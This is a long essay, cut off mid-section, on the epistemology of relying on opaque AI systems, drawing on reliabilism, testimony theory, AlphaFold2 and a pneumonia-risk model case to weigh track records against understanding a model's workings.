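# Does the opacity of AI systems justify withholding reliance on them?

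## What is it that nobody understands about a generative model?

A generative model is a computer system that produces text, images or actions after training on large amounts of data. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which powers chat assistants such as ChatGPT and "agents", programs that browse the web, write software or buy things for a user. Almost a billion people use systems of this kind in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment published in February 2026 and written by a team that includes more than 100 independent experts. The report states that the models' inner workings "remain poorly understood".

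One response to the opacity of AI systems is that nobody should rely on a machine whose makers cannot explain how it arrives at its answers. Another is that people rely on each other even though nobody can explain in detail how a human brain does this either. Both responses depend on what "understand" means. Developers understand a good deal about their models, so it helps to begin with what they know.

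### How a language model is built

A language model is a neural network, a very large number of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. The model gets from question to answer entirely by arithmetic of roughly this kind.

The network works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that encodes something like its possible meanings. The network, a transformer, passes these vectors through a series of blocks that mix in information from the earlier text. The vector for "bat" may start out with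 features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the passage. The network then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

The weights come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict each next token from the ones before. An algorithm measures how far off the prediction was, works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly higher or lower, and shifts all the weights at once:

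θ′ = θ − εg

Here θ is the whole set of weights, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and ε is a small step size. Pre-training covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens, or sometimes hundreds, of thousands of specialised chips.

A model trained only to predict text can continue a passage but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and suitable responses. They also have people rate its outputs, and adjust the weights to make the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that a computer can verify, and they train many recent models to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Throughout this training, no one writes down a method for explaining a contract or planning a trip.

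### Workings and behaviour

A developer knows a language model's architecture, training procedure and every weight. Keller and Eisenmann use David Marr's account of understanding to ask what is left to know. Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing system means understanding the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical material that carries out the procedure. For a language model, developers chose the training objective, the transformer software lays down the matrix multiplications, and engineers know the chips. All three levels therefore look easy to understand, yet nobody can predict from the objective, the data and the architecture which capabilities the model will develop.

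The gap in understanding is in the procedure that produces a model's answer. The model runs the same multiplications for every question, but training has tuned its weights so that particular combinations of them do particular jobs, which nobody designed or labelled. If a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, its developer can print out every number that passed through the network and still be unable to say whether the answer rests on something like a stored fact, the wording of the question, or both. *LLMs are weird, man*, a 2025 post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, contrasts this with older software. Its author can state exactly how an ordinary program encodes the number two, but not how Anthropic's AI assistant Claude encodes two as a concept.

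A very small network shows what the missing knowledge would look like. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, describe one that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has two units in the middle and nine adjustable numbers. Here is one setting that works:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)  
y = h₁ − 2h₂

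It is easy to explain how this does the job. The unit h₁ counts the ones. The unit h₂ rises above zero only when both inputs are 1, and subtracting it twice cancels the count. But there is another setting that works just as well:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  
y = h₁ + h₂

This network measures the difference between the inputs instead of counting. The two networks give the same outputs on all four permitted pairs of inputs, so their *behaviour*, the outputs anyone can observe, is identical on those pairs. Their *workings*, the internal processes that turn an input into an output, are different, and the difference can matter. For example, given the inputs 2 and 0, which neither network was set up to handle, the counting network outputs 0 and the other outputs 2.

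Anyone patient can work out an explanation from the weights of a model that has only nine, but a large model can have hundreds of billions. Size may not be the only problem. Boge points out in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that even in fairly small networks, it is not clear at first what the individual units contribute.

The claim that nobody understands generative models is about their workings, and it does not mean that nobody has any idea what they will do. A person can know a great deal about a model's behaviour while knowing next to nothing about how it works. Developers, companies and academics test models constantly, and users learn roughly where they go wrong. This knowledge is also incomplete, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict performance in real use.

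### Opaque to whom?

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of science and predates language models. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, wrote about simulations that run too fast and have too many steps for anyone to follow. He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether to accept the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

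Opacity on this definition is always opacity to someone. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on simulation and machine learning in astronomy, similarly calls some opacity perspectival, meaning that it arises only for some users of an algorithm. Anyone who calls a model opaque therefore needs to say to whom, and the answer depends on where the opacity comes from.

Jenna Burrell's paper *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. Companies withhold their training data, methods and often their weights, partly to protect trade secrets, so users and outside researchers cannot examine them, though the company's own engineers can. The second is lack of technical training. Most users could not read the code or follow the mathematics if they had them, though a specialist could. The third is scale. The parts are so many and interact in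 so many ways that even an engineer with full access cannot see how they produce a given result. Schliesser's *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies this third kind as a variant of Humphreys's notion of opacity. It is also the only one of the three that could support the claim that nobody understands a generative model, since developers already have the access that disclosure would give outsiders and the training that a course in machine learning would give users.

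How deep does the opacity go? Boge and Grünke extend Humphreys's pair of definitions to three degrees, which differ in how much they generalise:

- A process is *opaque* to a person at a time if there is some relevant element that the person does not know at that time.
- It is *essentially opaque* to a person if this holds at every time.
- It is *fundamentally opaque* if it holds at every time for every possible knower.

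Boge and Grünke illustrate the difference with simulations for the ATLAS experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN. These can draw on about a million lines of code, and perhaps a hundred million once compiled into machine instructions. Presumably no human will ever review it all. But Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect with vastly greater powers of calculation, could go through it line by line, because the program fixes every step in advance. The same is true of a neural network. They therefore class both as only *contingently* opaque, because the obstacle is the limited capacity of the people examining them.

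"Nobody understands the workings" should then mean that every human being currently lacks some relevant piece of knowledge about them, which doesn't imply that people always will. Whether the opacity can lift depends on which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication does, a large model is essentially opaque to any human, and that will not change. If a shorter description is enough, such as "this unit counts the ones", the opacity might lift. Interpretability research looks for such descriptions by trying to identify what the internal states of a trained model represent and do. Humphreys's definition allows either reading. In his own comparison with mathematical proof, a step that one reader needs for the justification is trivial to another.

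If "all" is read strictly, nearly every advanced instrument is opaque to everyone. As Boge observes, makers of measuring instruments also know only up to a point how their devices operate in detail, and much of what they know is rule of thumb or practical experience. It is therefore easy to show that a language model is opaque, but because most advanced instruments are too, it is harder to show that its opacity is a reason to do anything about it.

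### The argument from opacity

People might respond to a model's opacity by withholding reliance. To *rely* on a source is to act or form beliefs on the assumption that it will get things right. People rely on timetables and thermometers in this sense, as well as on doctors. *Trust* is reliance that also treats the other party as answerable, so that failure counts as a betrayal and not only a disappointment. Someone who misses a train because of a misprinted timetable is annoyed, but the timetable has not betrayed her. The argument from opacity concerns plain reliance, so it does not depend on whether anyone can sensibly trust a language model.

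Withholding reliance on a model's output means not believing it or acting on it merely because the model produced it. Suppose the output is that a clause in a tenant's lease is unenforceable. A tenant who withholds reliance leaves the question open until a statute or a lawyer settles it. She does not conclude that the clause is enforceable, and she can still use the output as a hint about where to look.

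The argument then runs:

1. Nobody understands the workings of generative models.
2. One should rely on a source only if somebody understands its workings.
3. So one should withhold reliance on what generative models produce.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Premise 2 requires only that somebody understand the source, because requiring every user to understand it would rule out relying on nearly everything. A patient who cannot explain how an X-ray scanner works may still rely on it because engineers and physicists understand it. For the same reason, secrecy and lack of training do not support the argument, though they may be grounds for other complaints.

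Premise 1 is reasonably secure as long as "understands" means being able to say which learned computations produce a given answer. Premise 2 is far more contentious. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, contrasts two ways of justifying belief in an algorithm's output. One appeals to transparency, meaning reasons drawn from the algorithm's internal logic, and the other to reliability, which is indicated by a high frequency of accurate outputs. Premise 2 in effect requires transparency. Humphreys, who supplied the definition of opacity, thought computational science would have to give up that requirement.

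The best-known objection to premise 2 appeals to parity, since people are opaque too. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser 2026) remarks that human minds are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and sometimes to themselves. Nobody can say how a brain encodes the number two either. If premise 2 held without exception, people would have to withhold reliance on their colleagues, doctors and friends, which is absurd.

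A defender of the argument can reply that people do understand one another through *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what others do by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. A patient who knows nothing about her doctor's neurons still knows that the doctor wants her to recover, has read the test results and would be embarrassed to get it wrong. The defender holds that this is enough understanding to justify reliance, and that we have nothing comparable for a language model.

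The counterargument is that something comparable is available. Regular users of a model come to explain and predict its outputs in much the same vocabulary: it "thinks" the meeting is on Tuesday because an old email says so. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes further, arguing that such talk is unavoidable because mathematical descriptions of a model, though correct, are too undiscriminating to help anyone decide how far to trust a particular output. To decide that, people need a view of what the model has and has not understood. But the paper only partly supports the counterargument, since its main thesis is that understanding in language models is "pervasively polyphonic", or many-voiced, which makes it harder to ascribe belief, intention or knowledge to the model as a whole.

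"Understand" means different things in Premise 1 and the rejoinder. In Premise 1 it means knowing how something works, and nobody understands people in that sense. In the rejoinder it means making sense of someone through beliefs and desires, and users at least arguably understand models in that way. To single out generative models, a defender needs one sense of "understand" in which we understand people but not models, and a reason why reliance should require that kind of understanding.

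In a hypothetical firm, a manager has two advisers, a human colleague and a language model. Both have answered the same 1,000 questions from the firm's everyday work. Someone with the correct answers checked every reply and found that each adviser got 980 right. The example doesn't specify whether they missed the same 20, how serious the mistakes were, or how closely the next question will resemble the thousand. The manager now has a new question and no quick way to check the reply. Nobody can trace how either adviser gets from a question to an answer. Their records are the same, so some other difference between them would have to justify relying on the colleague but not the model.

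## Can you rely on a source you do not understand?

Premise 2 of the argument from opacity is that one should rely on a source only if somebody understands how it works. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long debated a similar question, whether a person can be justified in believing something when she has no idea why the belief is likely to be true.

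Alvin Goldman defended *reliabilism* in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), arguing that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. A process is reliable if it usually leads to true beliefs, as looking at something nearby in good light does and wishful thinking doesn't. On this view, a child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing that it is there, even though she knows nothing about retinas.

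Goldman also allowed that people can lose a justification they would otherwise have. In one of his examples, a man's parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that he had amnesia as a child and that his early memories are inventions. Although his memory is fine, he is no longer justified in believing what he remembers from that time. A consideration that removes justification in this way, like the parents' story, is a *defeater*. On one reading, the argument from opacity is that ignorance of a model's workings is a defeater for any belief based on its output.

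### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Laurence BonJour thought that reliability was not enough for justification. In a 1980 paper he imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable on certain subjects under normal conditions. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, and his power produced it. BonJour concluded that Norman is irrational to hold the belief, because as far as Norman can tell, only pure luck would make it true.

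In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a tiny thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device feeds accurate temperature readings straight into his thoughts. Truetemp thinks that it is 104 degrees, never wonders why he thinks so, and is right. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature.

Internalists such as BonJour and Lehrer conclude that a justified belief needs a reason that the believer can find by reflecting. Externalists hold that facts she is unaware of, such as the reliability of her eyesight, can be enough to justify a belief. Some accept that Norman is justified and say he seems unjustified only because clairvoyance is so odd. Goldman later argued instead that Norman does have a defeater. If Norman had thought about it, he would have realised that real clairvoyants would have left some evidence of their powers by now, and distrusted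 his hunch.

However, both stories combine two kinds of ignorance. Norman knows neither *how* his clairvoyance works nor *that* it works. Suppose he writes down his next 300 hunches about the President, checks each one in the newspapers, and finds that 297 were right. He still has no idea how he does it, but he now has the sort of reason that BonJour said he lacked. Truetemp could get one too, by checking his beliefs against a thermometer. Internalists and reliabilists can then agree that both men are justified. A full account of the mechanism would also have given them a reason, but they don't need it. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether a believer needs evidence of reliability, but neither position implies premise 2.

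The check does have to be independent of the source. Norman would learn nothing by comparing his hunches with more hunches, and asking a language model whether its last answer was correct has much the same weakness.

### Taking a model's word for it

A language model answers in sentences, so it is natural to compare its answers with testimony, the philosophers' term for what people tell each other. People learn most of what they know from testimony, including their own date of birth. Does a hearer need evidence that a speaker is reliable before believing them?

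Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to believe a speaker, such as experience of how often similar speakers have been right about similar subjects. The usual objection is that hardly anyone has done this checking. Small children, for example, believe their parents long before they can assess anyone's record.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that hearers have a default right to believe what they are told. In 1764 he wrote that human nature includes a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others say. Tyler Burge defended a default entitlement in 1993 on more abstract grounds. He argued that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is generally a source of truth, so a hearer may accept the message unless she has a stronger reason not to.

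Reid's argument is hard to extend to a source that may have no beliefs, because it relies on a tendency to say what one believes. Burge's argument extends further, and in 1998 he applied it to proofs by computer. But it works only if intelligibility is a decent sign of truth. A person who can talk fluently about tenancy law has usually studied it, whereas a language model can produce a fluent sentence about a lease whether or not the sentence is true. Training that rewards correct answers may well restore some of the connection between intelligibility and truth, but one has to check to find out how much.

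The reductionist's requirement also applies easily to AI systems, since a person can have independent reasons to expect the right answer from a language model, as they can with a thermometer or a columnist. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis on treating AI systems as testifiers, Bell remarks that most of the concepts philosophers use for such questions are anthropocentric. The concept of evidence that a source is usually right is an exception.

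If the default entitlement covers people and not models, we can trust a stranger's directions by default but need evidence that a chatbot is reliable before we trust it. This gives a defender of premise 2 a difference between people and models, but the difference has nothing to do with opacity. Neither Reid nor Burge required hearers to know how a speaker's brain works, and a good record could be enough evidence to trust a model.

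### Computational reliabilism

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies reliabilism to software and calls the result *computational reliabilism*. Its central claim is that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, so it also covers how the algorithm would perform in suitable cases that nobody has yet run. A good record is therefore evidence of reliability but not the same thing.

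Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so the theory also has to explain how people can tell that an algorithm has one. Durán says they use *reliability indicators*, which he compares to the grounds for relying on a microscope. A microscope's makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, its user knows what she is looking for, and her colleagues are competent to dispute what she reports.

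For algorithms, the indicators concern technical performance, the science built into the system, and how a wider community receives its results. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs, has all three. In early 2020 a team used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Its search method had a long history of success, and the science built into it included a graph of accepted relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Other researchers then debated the result. Some warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity, and the team accepted that limit.

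Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently detected a real difference between the two sets of photographs. But what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any accepted theory of criminality. Durán concludes that nobody was justified in believing its classifications.

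Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on spotting misleading statistics, suggested a simpler explanation, that the network may have learned to detect smiles. The photographs of non-criminals came from the web, where people tend to post pictures in which they look pleasant. If so, the network would do badly on new people who were all photographed the same way, which means it was never reliable at telling criminals from non-criminals.

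A serious objection to computational reliabilism is that choosing good indicators requires an idea of what could go wrong, such as knowing to worry about smiles, and that seems to require some idea of how the system works. Some of the indicators even concern what the programmers put into it. Durán admits that he has no full answer to how to weigh conflicting indicators, and he doesn't work out which ones matter for a particular system.

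I think the objection succeeds, but it doesn't rescue premise 2.

Bergstrom and West examined the photographs rather than the model's weights. A tester who knows what data a model learned from, what its training rewarded and which inputs cause similar models to make errors has plenty of evidence to work with, even if she cannot say which learned computations produce a given answer. For generative models, only the understanding of those computations is missing.

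A language model is still a harder case than BenevolentAI, because nobody builds a theory of contract law into it. Durán describes systems with no link to established knowledge as "just a bunch of data analysis", but he accepts that people can be justified in believing the outputs of such systems once the relevant community has assessed them against what it already knows. For the tenant with the doubtful clause, a lawyer would have to check the answer, and she would then be relying on the lawyer.

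### Medicines without a mechanism

Doctors have often relied on drugs that nobody understood. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades and still don't know exactly why it stabilises mood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London uses cases like these to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. London argues that medical knowledge of causes is often patchy or mistaken, so carefully testing a system's accuracy can be a better guide than an explanation.

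Relying on a plausible mechanism can also do harm. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. A randomised trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. Trial results, even without an explanation, would have guided the doctors better than their explanation did.

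The comparison with drugs supports relying on an opaque system only for the tasks it has been tested on. Every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, and a trial tests it for a specific purpose, dose and kind of patient. People may ask the same language model about both leases and chemotherapy. Evidence that aspirin relieves headaches isn't evidence that it cures malaria, and a model's success with leases may be equally poor evidence that it can answer questions about oncology.

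### AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2, which the AI company DeepMind released in 2021, did get this kind of testing. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the chain. It first looks up related chains from other organisms, because positions that tend to mutate together often touch in the folded protein. A neural network then predicts coordinates for the atoms and gives each part of the structure a confidence score. The engineers built some biological knowledge into the design, but nobody knows a general principle for deriving how a given protein folds, and nobody can extract one from the trained network.

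The evidence that AlphaFold2 works comes largely from CASP, a competition that has run since 1994. Its organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so no team can look up the answers or train on them. They give the teams only the amino acid chains and compare the predictions with the measured shapes. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

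By 2024 the system had predicted more than 200 million structures. The main public archive, which consists mostly of structures determined by experiment, held about 170,000 in 2020, so most of the predictions have no measured structure to compare them with. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, takes this as an objection to computational reliabilism, since neither standard validation nor expert knowledge can confirm a prediction about a protein nobody has measured. That is true of each such prediction, but CASP tests the system on proteins whose shapes the predictors don't know, so its results are evidence about further proteins. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely those proteins resemble the ones in the test.

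Zakharova is mainly interested in whether the predictions amount to scientific knowledge, and sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. Untested predictions are not scientific knowledge unless they follow from theories, laws or mechanisms that are.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, that is, based on principles that no human knows or can get at.

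Zakharova supports the second claim by comparing AlphaFold with paracetamol. Science can know that paracetamol reduces fever without knowing how, but that doesn't mean anyone knows it will work for a particular patient. Similarly, someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets knows the odds, but doesn't know from the odds alone that her ticket will lose. Zakharova keeps the first two claims and rejects the third, arguing that science as a collective enterprise can have knowledge that no individual scientist has.

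It can be reasonable to rely on a source whether or not that solution works. A doctor who gives a feverish patient paracetamol acts reasonably even if she doesn't *know* that it will work this time. Similarly, a drug researcher can reasonably use a predicted structure to decide which molecules to test first. Biologists disagree about how much further she should rely on it. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold predictions with experimental data in 2023 and found that even some predictions made with very high confidence were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

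### Who answers for an opaque model?

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that reliance in science involves more than good test results. Scientists constantly depend on work they lack the time or expertise to check. On a widely held view, they trust their colleagues and do not merely rely on them, so a colleague who fakes data or works carelessly has betrayed the others. Peer review, training and record-keeping help make this trust reasonable.

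Relying on an instrument also involves trusting people. A biologist who doesn't understand a microscope can trust the people who do to answer for it, and people who cross a bridge trust the engineers who built it. But Koskinen argues that scientists who depend on a deep neural network have no one to trust, because the network itself cannot be answerable for anything and nobody understands it well enough to answer for it fully.

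Koskinen is particularly concerned about choices that involve values. Scientists have to decide whether missing a real effect would be worse than reporting a false one, and their colleagues have to trust them to decide acceptably. A trained classifier can have such trade-offs built into it without anyone having chosen them, and it can fail in ways nobody foresaw. Koskinen describes a small, colourful patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. She accepts that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists actually use opaque systems, but objects that it deals with reliance and leaves out trust and responsibility.

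Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that she asks too much of a responsible person. People can take responsibility for a system by designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it works reliably, even if they don't understand everything that happens inside it. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, though they often have no idea why he did it. If responsibility required full understanding, scientists couldn't take responsibility for their own conclusions, because they don't have full access to their own thought processes.

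The example of the child shows that people can be answerable for something they don't understand, but not that anyone has reason to rely on it. A company that accepts liability for its model's mistakes does not thereby make the model accurate, just as a parent who pays for a broken window gives no one a reason to rely on the child. Peters's reply bears on reliance only where it requires developers to make the system reliable and check that it is.

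Koskinen answered that a researcher must at least be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind a classification. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters responds with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. Asked to justify the diagnosis, she cites the plaques in the image, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her earlier diagnoses. Her colleagues would normally accept this, even though something else in the image may have influenced her without her noticing. Peters thinks developers could offer comparable support for a model's output, provided they test whether the features they cite really influenced it.

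Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that we can rely on an opaque system without having to trust someone who understands it, provided that researchers who deserve our trust have compellingly established empirically that it is reliable in the given context. A biologist who uses a predicted structure trusts the CASP organisers to have kept the answers secret and measured the errors honestly. The organisers can answer for that without understanding the network.

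This seems right for AlphaFold2, where an atom is either close to its predicted position or not. It is less clearly right for a model that sorts job applications, because someone has to decide which applicants count as good before anyone can test whether the model finds them. Koskinen's worry about values has more force there, but it is a reason to want someone who can answer for the standard of success rather than someone who can trace the computation.

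### Neither instrument nor expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a record of correct outputs cannot by itself justify the belief that a deep learning model is reliable. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the same test but behave differently in use, much as the two tiny networks did when given inputs other than 0 and 1. A test set is also unlikely to include all the rare and peculiar cases that occur in the world. Because the model is opaque, scientists can seldom predict where it will fail.

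Duede then considers whether the usual grounds for relying on instruments could also justify relying on deep learning models. Some instruments work by exploiting a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a measurable charge. People can rely on such instruments without understanding them. Astronomers in the seventeenth century couldn't explain how their telescopes magnified, and alchemists used litmus to detect acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. They did need good reason to think that a stable physical process connected the instrument to the thing they were observing. On Duede's account, a deep learning model has no such connection, because its output comes from a mathematical function it learned.

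Other instruments, such as computer simulations, work by carrying out a procedure. Scientists who use them rely on knowing the principles behind the procedure and when those principles hold. They know the arithmetic that a neural network performs, but not what principles, if any, that arithmetic implements.

The grounds for relying on experts don't apply to neural networks either. Duede describes a physicist who accepts a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. The physicist can't follow the proof, but her belief is justified because someone can. Even if a neural network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them.

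Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. He thinks the justification belongs to a new category, which will probably involve experimenting on models the way scientists experiment on nature.

His history of instruments is evidence against premise 2, since nobody at the time understood how the telescope worked. It is also not obvious that physical causation made the difference. A network with fixed weights performs the same calculation every time, so in that respect it is as stable as a lens. But astronomers could find out by trial which conditions gave a good image, and those conditions were fairly few. People can ask a language model endlessly varied questions, and it is hard to tell which of them resemble the ones it has answered correctly. Users, unlike the astronomers, therefore don't know where the system stops working. They might learn this by understanding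 the mechanism, but they might also learn it through extensive, well-designed testing.

### What is left of the premise

A fact about a model is a defeater only if it gives some reason to think that the model's output is false or that the model is unreliable on this kind of question. Examples include the suggestion that a face classifier is detecting smiles and the discovery that a colourful patch can make an image classifier label other objects as toasters. Nobody can trace how AlphaFold2 arrives at a structure, but this is equally true of the structures it gets right, so not knowing how a model works is not in itself a defeater.

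Without a default entitlement of the kind Burge defended, people need a positive reason to rely on a model, beyond the fact that nothing has gone wrong yet. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease, with no idea how well it does on tenancy law, is in roughly the same position as Norman with his first hunch. The answer may be correct, and the model may even be highly reliable on such questions, but she has no evidence that it is. The fact that human brains are opaque too doesn't give her any.

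Premise 2 would be more defensible if it said that one should rely on a source only if somebody has good evidence that it gets the relevant kind of question right. That evidence could include an understanding of how the source works, or its track record. The manager's two advisers have equally good records, so the revised premise gives her no reason to prefer the human colleague unless the same record is weaker evidence when it belongs to a model.

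## What does knowing the workings add to a good record?

The manager's human colleague and her language model have each answered 980 of 1,000 questions correctly. To infer from that record how either will do on the next question, she has to assume that the new question is relevantly like the old ones. The best epistemic argument for caring about opacity is that someone who understands how a system works can better judge whether that assumption holds.

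### What 980 out of 1,000 shows

Even if the new question is just like the old ones, the record leaves some uncertainty about the adviser's true error rate. Twenty errors in 1,000 questions is 2%, but the true rate could be higher or lower, because the number of errors varies by chance from one set of questions to the next. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. If the true rate were above 3.1%, the adviser would make 20 or fewer errors in 1,000 questions less than one time in forty.

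A perfect record leaves uncertainty too. If an adviser's true error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about

3/n

Checking 1,000 answers and finding no errors therefore puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.3%. To bring that limit down to one in 100,000, someone would have to check 300,000 answers and find no errors. At one answer a minute, eight hours a day, that would take 625 working days.

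These calculations apply to the colleague as much as to the model, and they assume that the tested questions are a random sample of the ones still to come. Suppose instead that a tenth of the new questions are of a kind the thousand didn't include, perhaps contracts under foreign law, and that the model gets 30% of those wrong. Its error rate is then

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

This is more than double the rate in the record and well outside the interval. More testing on the old kind of question wouldn't help. With 100,000 such questions and the same 2% error rate, the interval would shrink to about 1.9% to 2.1%, and the manager would be more confident in a figure that no longer applied.

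Something like this has happened in medicine. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), models passed medical tests and gained a reputation for reliable clinical knowledge, but real-world use then revealed limitations.

Testing the new kind of question as well would not fully solve the problem, because every new question differs from the old ones somehow, if only in its date or wording, and nobody can test every difference. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that past success is a reason to expect future success only if the conditions are relevantly similar, and that judging whether they are takes background knowledge about which conditions affect performance. Duede calls relying on past success without such knowledge "brute inductivism".

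Knowing a system's workings is one way to learn how it might behave on inputs its record doesn't cover. Anyone who has read the formulas for the two tiny networks described earlier can see that they may disagree on inputs other than 0 and 1 before any such input turns up.

### The patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. These scores are on the same scale as the face classifier's 0.954.

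Another of the project's models was less accurate but consisted of rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without it they would have been in much greater danger. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have removed the care that had kept their death rate low.

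The researchers inferred, rather than observed, that the neural networks must have learned this rule, since a less accurate model had. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they had no way to find out what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression. It had learned the same rule about asthma, but they could find the weight responsible and change it.

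In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a newer kind of readable model. It adds up separate scores for each of 46 facts about a patient and for a few pairs of facts, and a doctor can look at each score as a graph. The model was slightly more accurate than the other methods they compared, including logistic regression and random forests. It too treated asthma as lowering the risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the earlier project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients got care sooner or got more of it.

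A better record would not have exposed the problem. More patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed that asthmatics did well, because those asthmatics would also have gone to intensive care. Nobody could ethically have collected the missing cases, since that would have meant withholding treatment from asthmatics to see how many died. Opacity is most worrying in situations like this, where nobody can test the cases that matter most and the only warning may come from knowing what the model uses.

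Inspection exposed the rule, but it took medical knowledge to see that the rule was suspicious and to work out why it held. A tester with no access to the weights could also have found the rule by changing "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. With 46 facts, she could try each of them, and even all 1,035 pairs. Testing a language model this way would be much harder, because there is no list of the facts it uses and anything in a prompt might affect the answer. The tester has to guess what to vary, and even a rough idea of the workings would improve her guesses.

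### Knowing the subject instead of the system

Ramón Alvarado raises a similar objection to Durán's computational reliabilism. He argues that rigorous work requires knowing how and why a model fails, and that this is generally impossible with deep neural networks because nobody can trace an error to a particular step in the computation.

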